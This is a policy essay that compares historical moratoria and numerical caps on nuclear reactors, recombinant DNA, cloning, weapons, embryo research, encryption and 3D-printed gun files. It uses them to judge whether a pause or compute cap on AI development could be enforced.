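Wisconsin repealed its moratorium on new nuclear reactors in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Illinois lifted the last part of its ban at the start of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*). New Jersey followed in April, becoming the sixth state in a decade to repeal its moratorium in full (Kaufman, *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear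 moratorium*).

These states changed their laws because they wanted the electricity, even though there was still no federal waste repository. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) lists rising demand, climate goals and the hope of new jobs as reasons. The alliance promotes nuclear power, but Calderon gives similar reasons in California. New Jersey's old law required a federally approved disposal method that, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026), "was outdated and could not be met". Its new law accepts safe storage that complies with federal rules, which plants can already provide.

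None of the four states that repealed their moratoria between 2016 and 2022 has a new commercial reactor in operation, which is further evidence that cost was a larger obstacle than the moratoria.

Eight US states still have long-standing nuclear moratoria, according to an industry count in World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. GAIN, a federal programme that supports the nuclear industry, counted 12 states for December 2025 in its *State Activites in Nuclear Overview* (2025), but that count includes a broader range of restrictions and predates New Jersey's repeal.

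California has come close to changing its nuclear moratorium several times. The Sierra Club counts half a dozen failed attempts in twenty years, and another bill died in committee in January 2026 (LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025)). Calderon's AB 2647 originally exempted reactors whose designs had federal approval, but she reduced it to a study days before a committee hearing in April. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. It requires the energy commission to assess new nuclear plants by January 1, 2028, but leaves the moratorium in place (CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026)). In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), Calderon says the study will provide "the information to make a new choice".

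### Seven months in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, often by inserting a gene into bacteria. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic biology in the United States, ranked these experiments by how securely a laboratory had to contain them, from P1 for the least dangerous to P4 for the most. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge and a longtime opponent of the university, read about the plan in a newspaper and called a public hearing.

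Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. On July 7 the city council voted 5 to 4 for three months instead, covering only P3 and P4 experiments. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council called it a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests the city relied on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to cooperate. The council later added three months. Harvard still had to build its laboratory, so the moratorium probably delayed its experiments by less than six months.

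The council also created a citizens' review board. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research, but the city manager rejected that idea in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He chose ordinary residents, either seven or nine depending on the account. According to Cambridge Day, they included a doctor, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had experience in biological research. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They agreed unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

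The council voted 9 to 0 on February 7, 1977, to turn most of their advice into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to write safety manuals, train their staff and investigate unusual illnesses among them. A city committee would review proposals and inspect sites. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. Experiments that needed more containment than P3 remained illegal.

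That remaining ban moved some work abroad. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, a British military research site, to experiment with the human insulin gene in a P4 laboratory, which the NIH rules required and Cambridge did not allow. Contamination ruined the experiment. A team working with Genentech, a young California company, reached the goal first by using chemically synthesized DNA, which the NIH rules did not restrict in the same way.

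The ordinance covered companies as well as universities. When the council renewed the rules in 1981, one member argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). Biogen, which Gilbert had co-founded, opened laboratories in the city soon afterwards, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Clear local rules may have helped to attract companies, but being close to Harvard and MIT surely mattered more.

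### Laws against human cloning

To clone a mammal, scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, then transfer the resulting embryo to a womb. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb to result from 277 such eggs.

Germany had already outlawed human cloning in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Few people objected, because nobody could do it. But the drafters did not know how cloning would eventually work, and German lawyers have argued over whether the act covers the method used to create Dolly the sheep. The act forbids creating an embryo with the "same genetic information" as another person, but a clone also inherits a little DNA from the egg donor. The act's main definition of an embryo also refers to a fertilised egg, and cloning involves no fertilisation.

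A British court found a similar gap in November 2001, when a judge ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover embryos made without fertilisation. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made placing such an embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Higher courts overturned the ruling, and Parliament replaced the act in 2008 but kept reproductive cloning illegal. Scientists could still clone embryos for research if they had a licence.

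The US Congress could not agree on whether to ban cloning for research as well as cloning to produce babies. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban both, and it passed a similar bill in 2003. Most senators also opposed cloning babies, but supporters of stem cell research would not accept a ban that included research. Their opponents refused a narrower ban because it would have let scientists create and destroy cloned embryos. The Senate passed neither version. The Food and Drug Administration says that anyone attempting a cloned pregnancy would need its permission, and some states have their own bans.

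Congress never passed a statute banning human cloning, so the absence of cloned babies in the United States is poor evidence that a federal ban works. Three other obstacles probably did more to prevent cloning.

- Cloning remained difficult. When Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, they had transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving infants. Similar odds in people would mean many miscarriages and perhaps badly ill children.
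- Few people wanted it. Infertile couples usually have other ways to have a child, and cloning offered investors a small market with huge legal risks.
- Scientists and doctors disapproved. A panel of the US National Academies called for a legal ban in 2002, and a doctor who tried it would have risked a career.

Disapproval alone does not stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Editing an embryo was much easier than cloning a person, which suggests that technical difficulty had done more to prevent human cloning than laws or scientific norms had.

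### Technologies that societies declined

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that this kind of restraint is common. Her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* challenges the belief that companies or governments will inevitably build anything with great economic or military value. Her examples of restraint include human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and some medical research. For decades, US regulators blocked trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year.

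One objection is that some of these technologies were less tempting than they look. Most deaths from group A streptococcus occur in poorer countries, so a vaccine promised little profit, and high costs weakened the case for reactors. Grace allows that some weapons on her list may not have been useful. Apparent restraint can also be false, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme.

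The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause on AI would probably require something like a worldwide police state, because better methods and cheaper hardware would keep making powerful AI easier to build. Restrictions on reactors and cloning didn't require one, but the best examples of restraint have lasted about 50 years, and for most of that time there was no cheap way to do the banned work at home.

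Grace has the stronger argument on inevitability, since a few real examples are enough to disprove it. Her list is less useful for estimating the odds that a new moratorium will hold. That requires also counting the technologies that societies tried and failed to stop, which a list of successes can easily omit.

### How moratoria end

A release condition matters most when nobody acts. In that case a moratorium with an end date expires, whereas most others continue.

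| What ends the moratorium | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody | Cambridge, 1976 |
| An agency's finding | The agency, and often others whose work it must assess | California reactors, 1976 |
| A fully staffed regulator with rules in force | The president, Congress and the new regulator | S. 5493, the Senate version of the Sanders–Casar bill |
| A new statute | Both chambers, and the president unless they override a veto | S. 4214, Sanders's data centre bill |

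An expiry date is the condition most likely to end a moratorium early, but legislators can extend the moratorium or make it permanent. In 1997 California imposed a five-year moratorium on human reproductive cloning, and the legislature made the ban permanent before it expired. In Cambridge, one extension gave the review board time to finish its work, and the council then had rules to vote on. Supporters of a restriction with an expiry date have to win another vote to keep it, which they can do if the public still agrees with them. New York State Senator Kevin Parker has said he plans to propose a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects in the state.

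California's waste condition looked achievable in 1977. Federal nuclear regulators thought progress on disposal was good enough to keep licensing reactors, and a Californian legislator could reasonably have expected a repository within a decade or two. But the federal government failed to build one, and neither California nor its utilities could build one instead.

Some states require a political decision instead. Rhode Island and Vermont require their legislatures to approve a new nuclear plant, while Oregon requires both a federal repository and a statewide vote, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. A moratorium that lasts until the legislature passes a new statute is close to a permanent ban, because a legislature can always repeal a permanent ban by passing a statute. S. 4214 is of this type. It lists the safeguards its sponsors want in return for lifting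 the moratorium, but the list wouldn't make it easier to win the votes needed to lift it.

The pause in S. 5493 could end much sooner than California's moratorium because the president and Congress could themselves meet the conditions for ending it. Either could also prolong the pause. The bill's separate ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

Cambridge is the better model for a pause meant to buy time. Congress could set an end date, appoint a board to recommend rules before then, and require a vote on its advice. But Congress might do nothing, and development would then resume without any rules. Supporters would have to weigh that risk against the greater difficulty of passing an open-ended moratorium.

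### How AI differs

AI shares some of the features that helped these moratoria work. Like reactors, the largest training runs need costly, conspicuous sites, and only a few companies can afford them. As with recombinant DNA, some of the people raising the alarm work in the field. Biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments in 1974, two years before the Cambridge vote.

But California could stop new reactors by telling an existing commission not to certify them, and AI has no equivalent commission. Demand for AI is also much stronger than demand for reactors was. Utilities were already cancelling reactors when California acted, while investment in AI is still growing rapidly. A moratorium on AI would have to stop people who want to continue and can pay for it, which the reactor and cloning laws rarely had to do.

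Professional disapproval is also weaker in AI than in human cloning. A doctor who cloned a child would probably lose the right to practise, but an engineer who builds a more capable model can expect a promotion. Even *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask engineers to stop. Small-scale work matters more in AI than in nuclear power. AI researchers can find better training methods in small experiments, whereas testing ideas on a laptop does little to make a reactor cheaper. If a moratorium stopped only the largest training runs, companies could combine several years of better methods as soon as it ended.

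Cambridge also had safety rules ready to use. The NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, the day of the first city hearing, so the review board only had to decide whether they were strict enough. A similar board for AI might need more than seven months, because it would have to judge systems whose dangers experts still dispute, without an agreed set of containment levels to start from.

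## Do numerical caps hold?

Numerical caps have held when an outsider could count what the law limited, or when nobody was able or eager to exceed the limit. In 1985 Congress capped the MX missile at 50, although the president wanted 100. A 1993 ban on research towards very small nuclear weapons was much harder to apply, and Congress repealed it after ten years. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, although the law against testing expired in 1998. Britain has kept a 14-day limit on growing human embryos since 1990, but for most of that time scientists could not keep one alive that long.

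### Fifty missiles

The Air Force once planned to deploy 200 MX missiles in a form that could survive a Soviet attack (Zwart, 1986). By 1985, President Reagan wanted 100 in existing silos near Cheyenne, Wyoming (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Cuts MX Request for ’86*, 1985). Opponents thought the silos were too easy to hit. The Senate forced Reagan to accept 50. Time's *Half Full* reports that the Defense Department had hoped to build 48 more missiles in fiscal year 1986, reduced that to 21 and settled for 12.

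The final law, the U.S. Congress's *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1986* (1985), allowed no more than 50 MX missiles in the old silos "at any time". It also barred spending to convert a 51st silo, buy the conversion equipment, or order parts with long delivery times for a 51st missile. A violation would therefore have appeared in contracts and construction work long before a 51st missile was in the ground. Congress could check the budget and send auditors, and Soviet satellites could photograph the silos.

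The limit constrained the administration. The Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* called the Senate's decision an extremely rare attempt by Congress to curtail a major weapon already under way. Pentagon officials vowed to keep pursuing 100 missiles. By September, however, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had written that the Pentagon had "no problem" with 50, though he planned to ask for 21 more as spares and for tests (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985)).

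The limit allowed more MX missiles only if Congress passed another law authorising a different way of basing them. Reagan later proposed putting 50 more on trains. In August 1989 the Senate voted 61 to 39 to set aside an attempt to cut the rail programme's funding, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 152*. But by then President George H. W. Bush planned to move the existing 50 missiles onto the trains instead of adding more, and he cancelled the trains in 1991 as the Cold War ended. The Air Force never deployed more than 50 MX missiles and retired the last one in 2005.

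Congress capped only the MX, the missile it disliked, and did not limit the total number of American warheads. The same act had a separate section on a small mobile missile meant to complement the MX, and the Navy later deployed a new submarine missile that carried several warheads.

### Five kilotons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force wanted a small nuclear warhead that could destroy underground bunkers. According to *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, a Congressional Research Service report (Medalia 2003), Congress responded in 1993 by barring the Energy Department from research and development that "could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The limit set a minimum yield, so larger weapons stayed lawful. The House committee behind the ban feared that smaller weapons would blur the line between conventional and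 nuclear war.

The ban's limit in kilotons was precise, but only a finished weapon has a yield to measure. Because the ban applied to research, officials had to judge what a project might lead to. It exempted work on test devices, on the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and on the threat from other countries' weapons. In 1999 the department's chief lawyer concluded that any project's legality was "highly fact dependent". The department was unsure whether it could help the Pentagon study ways of destroying buried targets, and in 2000 Congress had to pass a provision allowing limited research on this. Medalia points out that the ban's wording might have made a paper study or a computer model illegal.

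The precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill uses the same phrase, covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The weapons ban caused years of doubt even though it applied to one government department with a few laboratories and its own lawyers. Private AI companies would have to interpret the phrase under threat of prison.

It is hard to find a weapon that the ban prevented. Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons* reports that Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons complex, told the Senate in 2003 that the military had no requirement for a new nuclear weapon. A former weapons official at the Livermore laboratory told Medalia that most of the promising low-yield designs were above five kilotons anyway. The ban probably did discourage studies, and the George W. Bush administration complained of a "chilling effect" on its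 scientists.

In support of the ban, a senator quoted by the American Institute of Physics said that no nation had developed lower-yield nuclear weapons since it took effect. But Medalia (2002) records in *Nuclear Weapons* that Pakistan claimed to have tested low-yield tactical weapons in 1998.

When the Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the ban in 2003, much of the argument was about which stages of weapons work to allow. Weapons designers work in numbered phases, starting with concepts, feasibility studies and initial designs. Full-scale engineering begins in phase 3, when costs usually jump. The House wanted to keep the ban but permit the early phases. The Senate voted to repeal it and require specific approval from Congress before engineering began. John Spratt, who co-wrote the ban, conceded in the Congressional Record that the administration had basically won the argument,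 since both versions allowed research.

Bush signed the final act on November 24, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*. The act followed the Senate's approach, which was a weaker restriction but easier to enforce, because Congress can detect a request for hundreds of millions of dollars more easily than a scientist's intentions. In 2018 Congress approved a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead. Outside analysts estimated its yield at about five kilotons, and the Navy had deployed it by early 2020.

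### Nuclear tests

The 1992 testing law stopped American nuclear tests until July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, mainly to make warheads safer, and barred all tests after that "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". Congress put these terms in an annual spending act, but they applied well beyond that fiscal year, and the last one is still in the U.S. Code under *Testing of nuclear weapons*. The halt also stopped British tests, because Britain used the Nevada site and had none of its own.

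President Clinton used none of the 15 tests. In July 1993 he said the country's weapons were already safe and reliable. He accepted that more tests would have some benefits, but thought they would lead other countries to resume testing and would damage American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Between then and July 1996, China tested seven times and France six times, but Clinton kept extending the moratorium. He wanted a worldwide test ban treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996.

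The release condition was met less than two years later. India tested a nuclear weapon on May 11, 1998, and Pakistan did later that month, so the statutory ban ended by its own terms. But every president since has continued the moratorium as a matter of policy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) calls it voluntary.

American weapons scientists found other ways to learn what they needed. They use computer models and subcritical experiments, which put plutonium under extreme pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024. The United States had also done more explosive tests than any other country, 1,054 by its own count. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up.

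Large nuclear tests are easy to detect because they shake the ground. In August 1997 more than 40 seismic stations picked up an event near Russia's Arctic test site. American officials suspected a nuclear explosion, but independent experts traced the event to the sea floor and the CIA dropped its claim. The organisation preparing for the test ban treaty is now building a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that the network is more than 90 percent ready. But international teams can't inspect a suspected test site until the treaty comes into force, and the United States and China are among the countries that still have to ratify it.

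Small tests are harder to count. A country can set off a nuclear device inside a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. On September 30, 2026, American scientists imitated this with chemical explosives about 300 metres below the Nevada desert, to get better at recognising a hidden nuclear test. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America’s Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026) stresses that the experiment was not nuclear. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American officials suspect China of using the cavity method.

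In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not include nuclear explosions (Madhani, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) then reported that the annual defence bill would end the moratorium, but it quoted the wording of the 1992 clause, under which the ban had already lapsed. Members of Congress introduced bills to block a resumption, according to the Arms Control Association.

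The administration still hasn't decided whether to begin a nuclear testing programme. A senior State Department official told the Senate so in March 2026, though he did not rule out underground explosions (Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026)). The administration had still not given a clear answer after the September experiment, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. In November a Russian envoy urged nuclear states to keep their moratoria and said Russia would respond in proportion to any test (Comănescu (2026), *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). An American test would take two to three years to prepare, which gives Congress time to refuse funding.

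### Fourteen days

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbids keeping a human embryo in a laboratory after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a band of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail line, and once it has formed, an embryo can rarely split into twins. The act presumes that the streak has appeared by the end of day 14, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. A scientist who exceeds the limit can face ten years in prison.

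Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose committee proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984, defended setting it as a number of days, arguing that anyone can count to 14. Each research project needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, a public regulator that also inspects laboratories and their records to check compliance.

For about 25 years the 14-day limit constrained almost nobody, because embryos rarely survived in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days. Both teams deliberately stopped before day 14. No US federal law required the New York team to stop, which suggests that scientists' own guidelines helped persuade it to do so.

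Pressure to move the limit grew as soon as scientists could reach it. They want to study the following two weeks, when the heart and nervous system start to form and some serious birth defects begin. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research removed growing human embryos past 14 days from the list of experiments it forbids outright. In November 2024 the British regulator recommended raising the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do. Opponents reply that a limit is worth little if it moves whenever somebody is about to cross it. But the Warnock committee chose 14 days as a compromise, and Parliament can reasonably revisit a compromise when the possible benefits change.

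Some scientists already work instead with structures that resemble early embryos but are made from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel described models similar to an embryo at 14 days. The British act was not written with such models in mind, and researchers in Britain have drawn up a voluntary code for them.

### Why these caps held or failed

One explanation is that a cap holds where the units are few, visible and owned by the state, or where nobody can yet reach the limit. This explanation fits the MX well and the other three cases less well.

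| Cap | Who owned the units | Could an outsider count them? | Did anyone want to pass the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MX missiles | The government | Yes | Yes, from the start |
| No research towards weapons under five kilotons | The government | No, because research has no yield | Some officials, mostly after 2001 |
| 15 nuclear tests, then none | The government | Yes, except for very small tests | Not enough to use the 15 |
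| 14 days for embryos | Universities and clinics | Yes, through licences and records | Few before 2016, more since |

The low-yield ban shows that state ownership isn't enough to make a ban hold. The government owned every laboratory involved, but nobody could tell from a study whether it would lead to a forbidden weapon, and the administration that had to obey the ban wanted it repealed.

A large nuclear test is too visible for a president to carry out secretly, but that doesn't explain why presidents held back after the law had lapsed. They had other sources of knowledge and expected to lose more from foreign tests than they would gain from their own. The law may have helped by starting the moratorium, but these incentives mostly explain why it has continued since 1998.

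The British case suggests that licensing can replace state ownership. For ten years, scientists have been able to grow embryos almost to the 14-day limit, and no licensed laboratory is known to have crossed it. A laboratory that did could lose its licence, and the people responsible could lose their careers. Embryos for research are also scarce, because couples have to donate them.

A better explanation is that a cap holds when somebody with the power to stop the work can count the units, and when the people it restricts can tolerate the limit. Only two of the four caps, the MX cap from 1985 and the embryo limit since 2016, have faced people who clearly wanted to exceed the limit and were able to. Both held, but two cases are weak evidence that a law restricting some of the richest companies in the world would hold too.

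### What an AI cap would count

The closest thing in AI to a missile is a large training run, but outsiders can see the data centre and not the run inside it. Private companies also own the data centres, so a government would need a licensing system like Britain's or some way to monitor the chips.

AI models also differ from missiles because a company can copy a finished model onto as many machines as it can afford, while the Air Force could not copy its 50 MX missiles or the 500 warheads they carried. The MX law limited the total deployed, whereas the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations applies to each system separately, so ten companies could each train 20 models at 9 × 10^24 operations without breaking the law.

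A cap based on an AI system's score on a test of ability is as hard to apply to unfinished work as a weapons cap in kilotons. Congress eventually solved this problem for weapons by having the restriction begin at full-scale engineering. An AI law could have its restriction begin at the start of a large training run, which also needs a big budget and a management decision. But unlike early work on a warhead, which produces drawings and calculations, early work in AI produces small models that already run.

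A cap on training compute is most like the 14-day limit on growing embryos. Compute and days both accumulate as the work goes on, and a laboratory can record them and stop at the limit. The British act also makes scientists stop if the primitive streak, the feature that worried Parliament, appears before day 14. An AI law could likewise make developers stop at 10^25 operations or at the first sign of a listed ability, whichever came first.

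The comparison fails in one important way, because better training methods steadily raise the level of ability that a compute cap allows. Better culture methods let scientists reach the 14-day limit but did not change what it allowed, since an embryo at day 14 has reached about the same stage in 2026 as it would have in 1990.

Weapons improve under a fixed cap too. Medalia notes that greater accuracy sharply reduces the yield needed to destroy a target, so 50 accurate missiles can do more than 50 inaccurate ones. But there is still a limit to what each warhead can destroy, and Congress never had to lower the MX limit to keep its effect. As AI methods improve, a compute cap would need regular cuts to stay effective, and opponents could fight every one. Companies would also have more to gain by breaking the cap, since they could use the better methods on a much larger training run.

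### How to find out whether an AI cap could hold

Officials could test whether inspectors can count training compute before Congress relies on them to do it. The nuclear test ban organisation runs similar exercises. In late 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, where organisers had planted evidence of an imaginary nuclear test and one group played the country under suspicion. In an AI exercise, a company could hide a run of 2 × 10^25 operations among its ordinary work, perhaps split between several sites, and inspectors could try to find it using only the access the law would give them. If they regularly missed it, a cap at 10^25 would depend on companies' honesty.

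What a cheat could gain also matters. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that rivals could not significantly advance their nuclear weapons through tests too small to detect. Nobody has established anything similar for AI. Each year, researchers could ask a strong team, working under tight security, to build the most dangerous model it could below the proposed cap. If the team produced a model that could break into well-defended computers, companies could obey the cap without making anyone much safer.

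Neither exercise would show whether a company would stop a run it badly wanted to finish. Britain had the advantage of putting its limit, regulator and records in place 26 years before anyone came close to day 14. Congress could copy this by setting a cap somewhat above the largest current run and licensing the few developers near it. Companies would lose little at first, and the cap would be tested when one of them reached it. But a cap that high would not restrict the systems that already worry people. The Sanders–Casar threshold would stop work that companies can already do, so it would face resistance from the first day. The MX limit did too, but it covered a government-owned stockpile that could be counted.

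## Can a ban reach software that is easily copied?

A ban can reach unpublished software and the companies that sell software or run it for customers, but it can seldom reach the copies that people already have. In the 1990s, American export rules kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, but they could not stop a free encryption program from spreading around the world. Model weights are also files, so a law passed now would come too late to stop people from copying the ones that developers have already published.

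A law against software can aim to stop people from making it, copying it or using it, and may succeed at one aim but fail at another. One programmer with a laptop can write most software, so it is hard to stop people from making it unless the work needs rare equipment. Copying is even harder to stop, because a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Officials can restrict use fairly well when a bank or phone company has to install the program, but poorly when somebody runs it at home.

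### The export limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. American intelligence agencies worried that it would stop them from reading foreign messages. Until 1996 the State Department classed encryption software as a munition, and anyone exporting it needed a licence, though Americans could always make and use strong encryption within the country. President Clinton then moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Both departments' rules were executive measures, written under powers Congress had delegated by statute, so an administration could relax them without a vote in Congress.

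Officials had earlier tried to discourage cryptography research itself. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how a National Security Agency employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

The export rules worked partly as a numerical cap. For much of the 1990s, a company could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Trying every value of a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every value of a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

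Officials could easily check the 40-bit limit on exported encryption, but faster computers made keys of that length easier to find. In 1995 a French student found one in about eight days, using idle computers. In early 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit exports by companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys, a condition the government dropped in 1998. That summer a campaign group showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days. The limits were meant to help American intelligence, but they also left foreign customers of American companies exposed to thieves.

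Meanwhile a much stronger program was spreading for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which was released from outside the United States in 1992. Federal investigators spent about three years deciding whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in 1996 without charging him, but even a prosecution would not have removed the copies people already had.

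The rules also exempted printed matter. The State Department told an American engineer that he could export a cryptography textbook, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. PGP's supporters therefore printed its source code, the text that programmers write, in books and shipped them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program in 1997. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not stop these exports.

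### What the rules delayed

Strong encryption remained uncommon even after PGP spread, because most people found PGP hard to use and relied on whatever protection came with their web browser or operating system. American companies made most of those products, and they obeyed the export rules because they had staff, offices and government contracts to lose. Some sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, while others sold one weak version everywhere, so Americans got less protection too.

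The government was less successful at home. It tried to persuade companies to give copies of their customers' encryption keys to approved third parties, so that police could obtain them. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* finds that worries about privacy, security and cost defeated this plan, and that the evidence against it was overwhelming by 1997.

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed the export rules for encryption. Companies could now sell retail products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single government review, and programmers could put public source code on the internet after notifying officials. Diffie and Landau report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the industry saw the change as a victory after a long struggle with the government.

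The rules therefore failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, but they probably delayed its everyday use by several years. Intelligence agencies may have learned a great deal in that time, though outsiders cannot measure how much. The rules also harmed security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption of the 1990s, because the sites' software still supported it.

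### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the code, for his academic paper about it and for his instructions in plain English. He sued, arguing that the requirement violated his First Amendment right to free speech.

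In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that source code can be protected expression. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code can also control a computer, but Fletcher answered that a practical function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

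She then objected to the licensing system as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. The ruling did not cover object code, the machine-readable form of source code. The court withdrew the ruling that autumn to rehear the case with more judges, then dropped the rehearing after the government changed its rules.

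Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled in his favour on the main legal point. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

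These cases were less hostile to regulation than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests. Martin wrote that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". He sent the case back to a lower court to apply this test to the relaxed rules, so he never decided whether the old ones were lawful.

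In 2001, a third appeals court upheld a ban on code. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and the court allowed an order against posting it because the order addressed what the program did rather than the ideas in it. Film studios also used the law to shut down a company that sold DVD-copying software. But the free program had already spread to many other websites, and the studios never got rid of it.

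### Files for printing guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department cited its arms export rules and ordered the company to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The federal government settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018.

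New Jersey responded with its own law, which made it a crime to give anyone in the state except licensed gun manufacturers a digital file that can be used to 3D-print a gun or gun part. The law also forbids unlicensed people to print the guns. The ban on printing is easier to enforce after the fact, because police who find a printed gun have physical evidence, while someone can delete a file or hide it among thousands of others.

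The law changed the behaviour of its main target, Defense Distributed. The company put its files back online in 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. But other websites may not screen anyone, and a friend in Pennsylvania can email the same file to someone in New Jersey.

In February 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously dismissed the company's challenge to the law. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She observed that robbing a bank might be a good way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a constitutional right to rob one. She wrote that courts should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the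 code communicates, if anything. The company had not described its files in enough detail for the court to apply this test.

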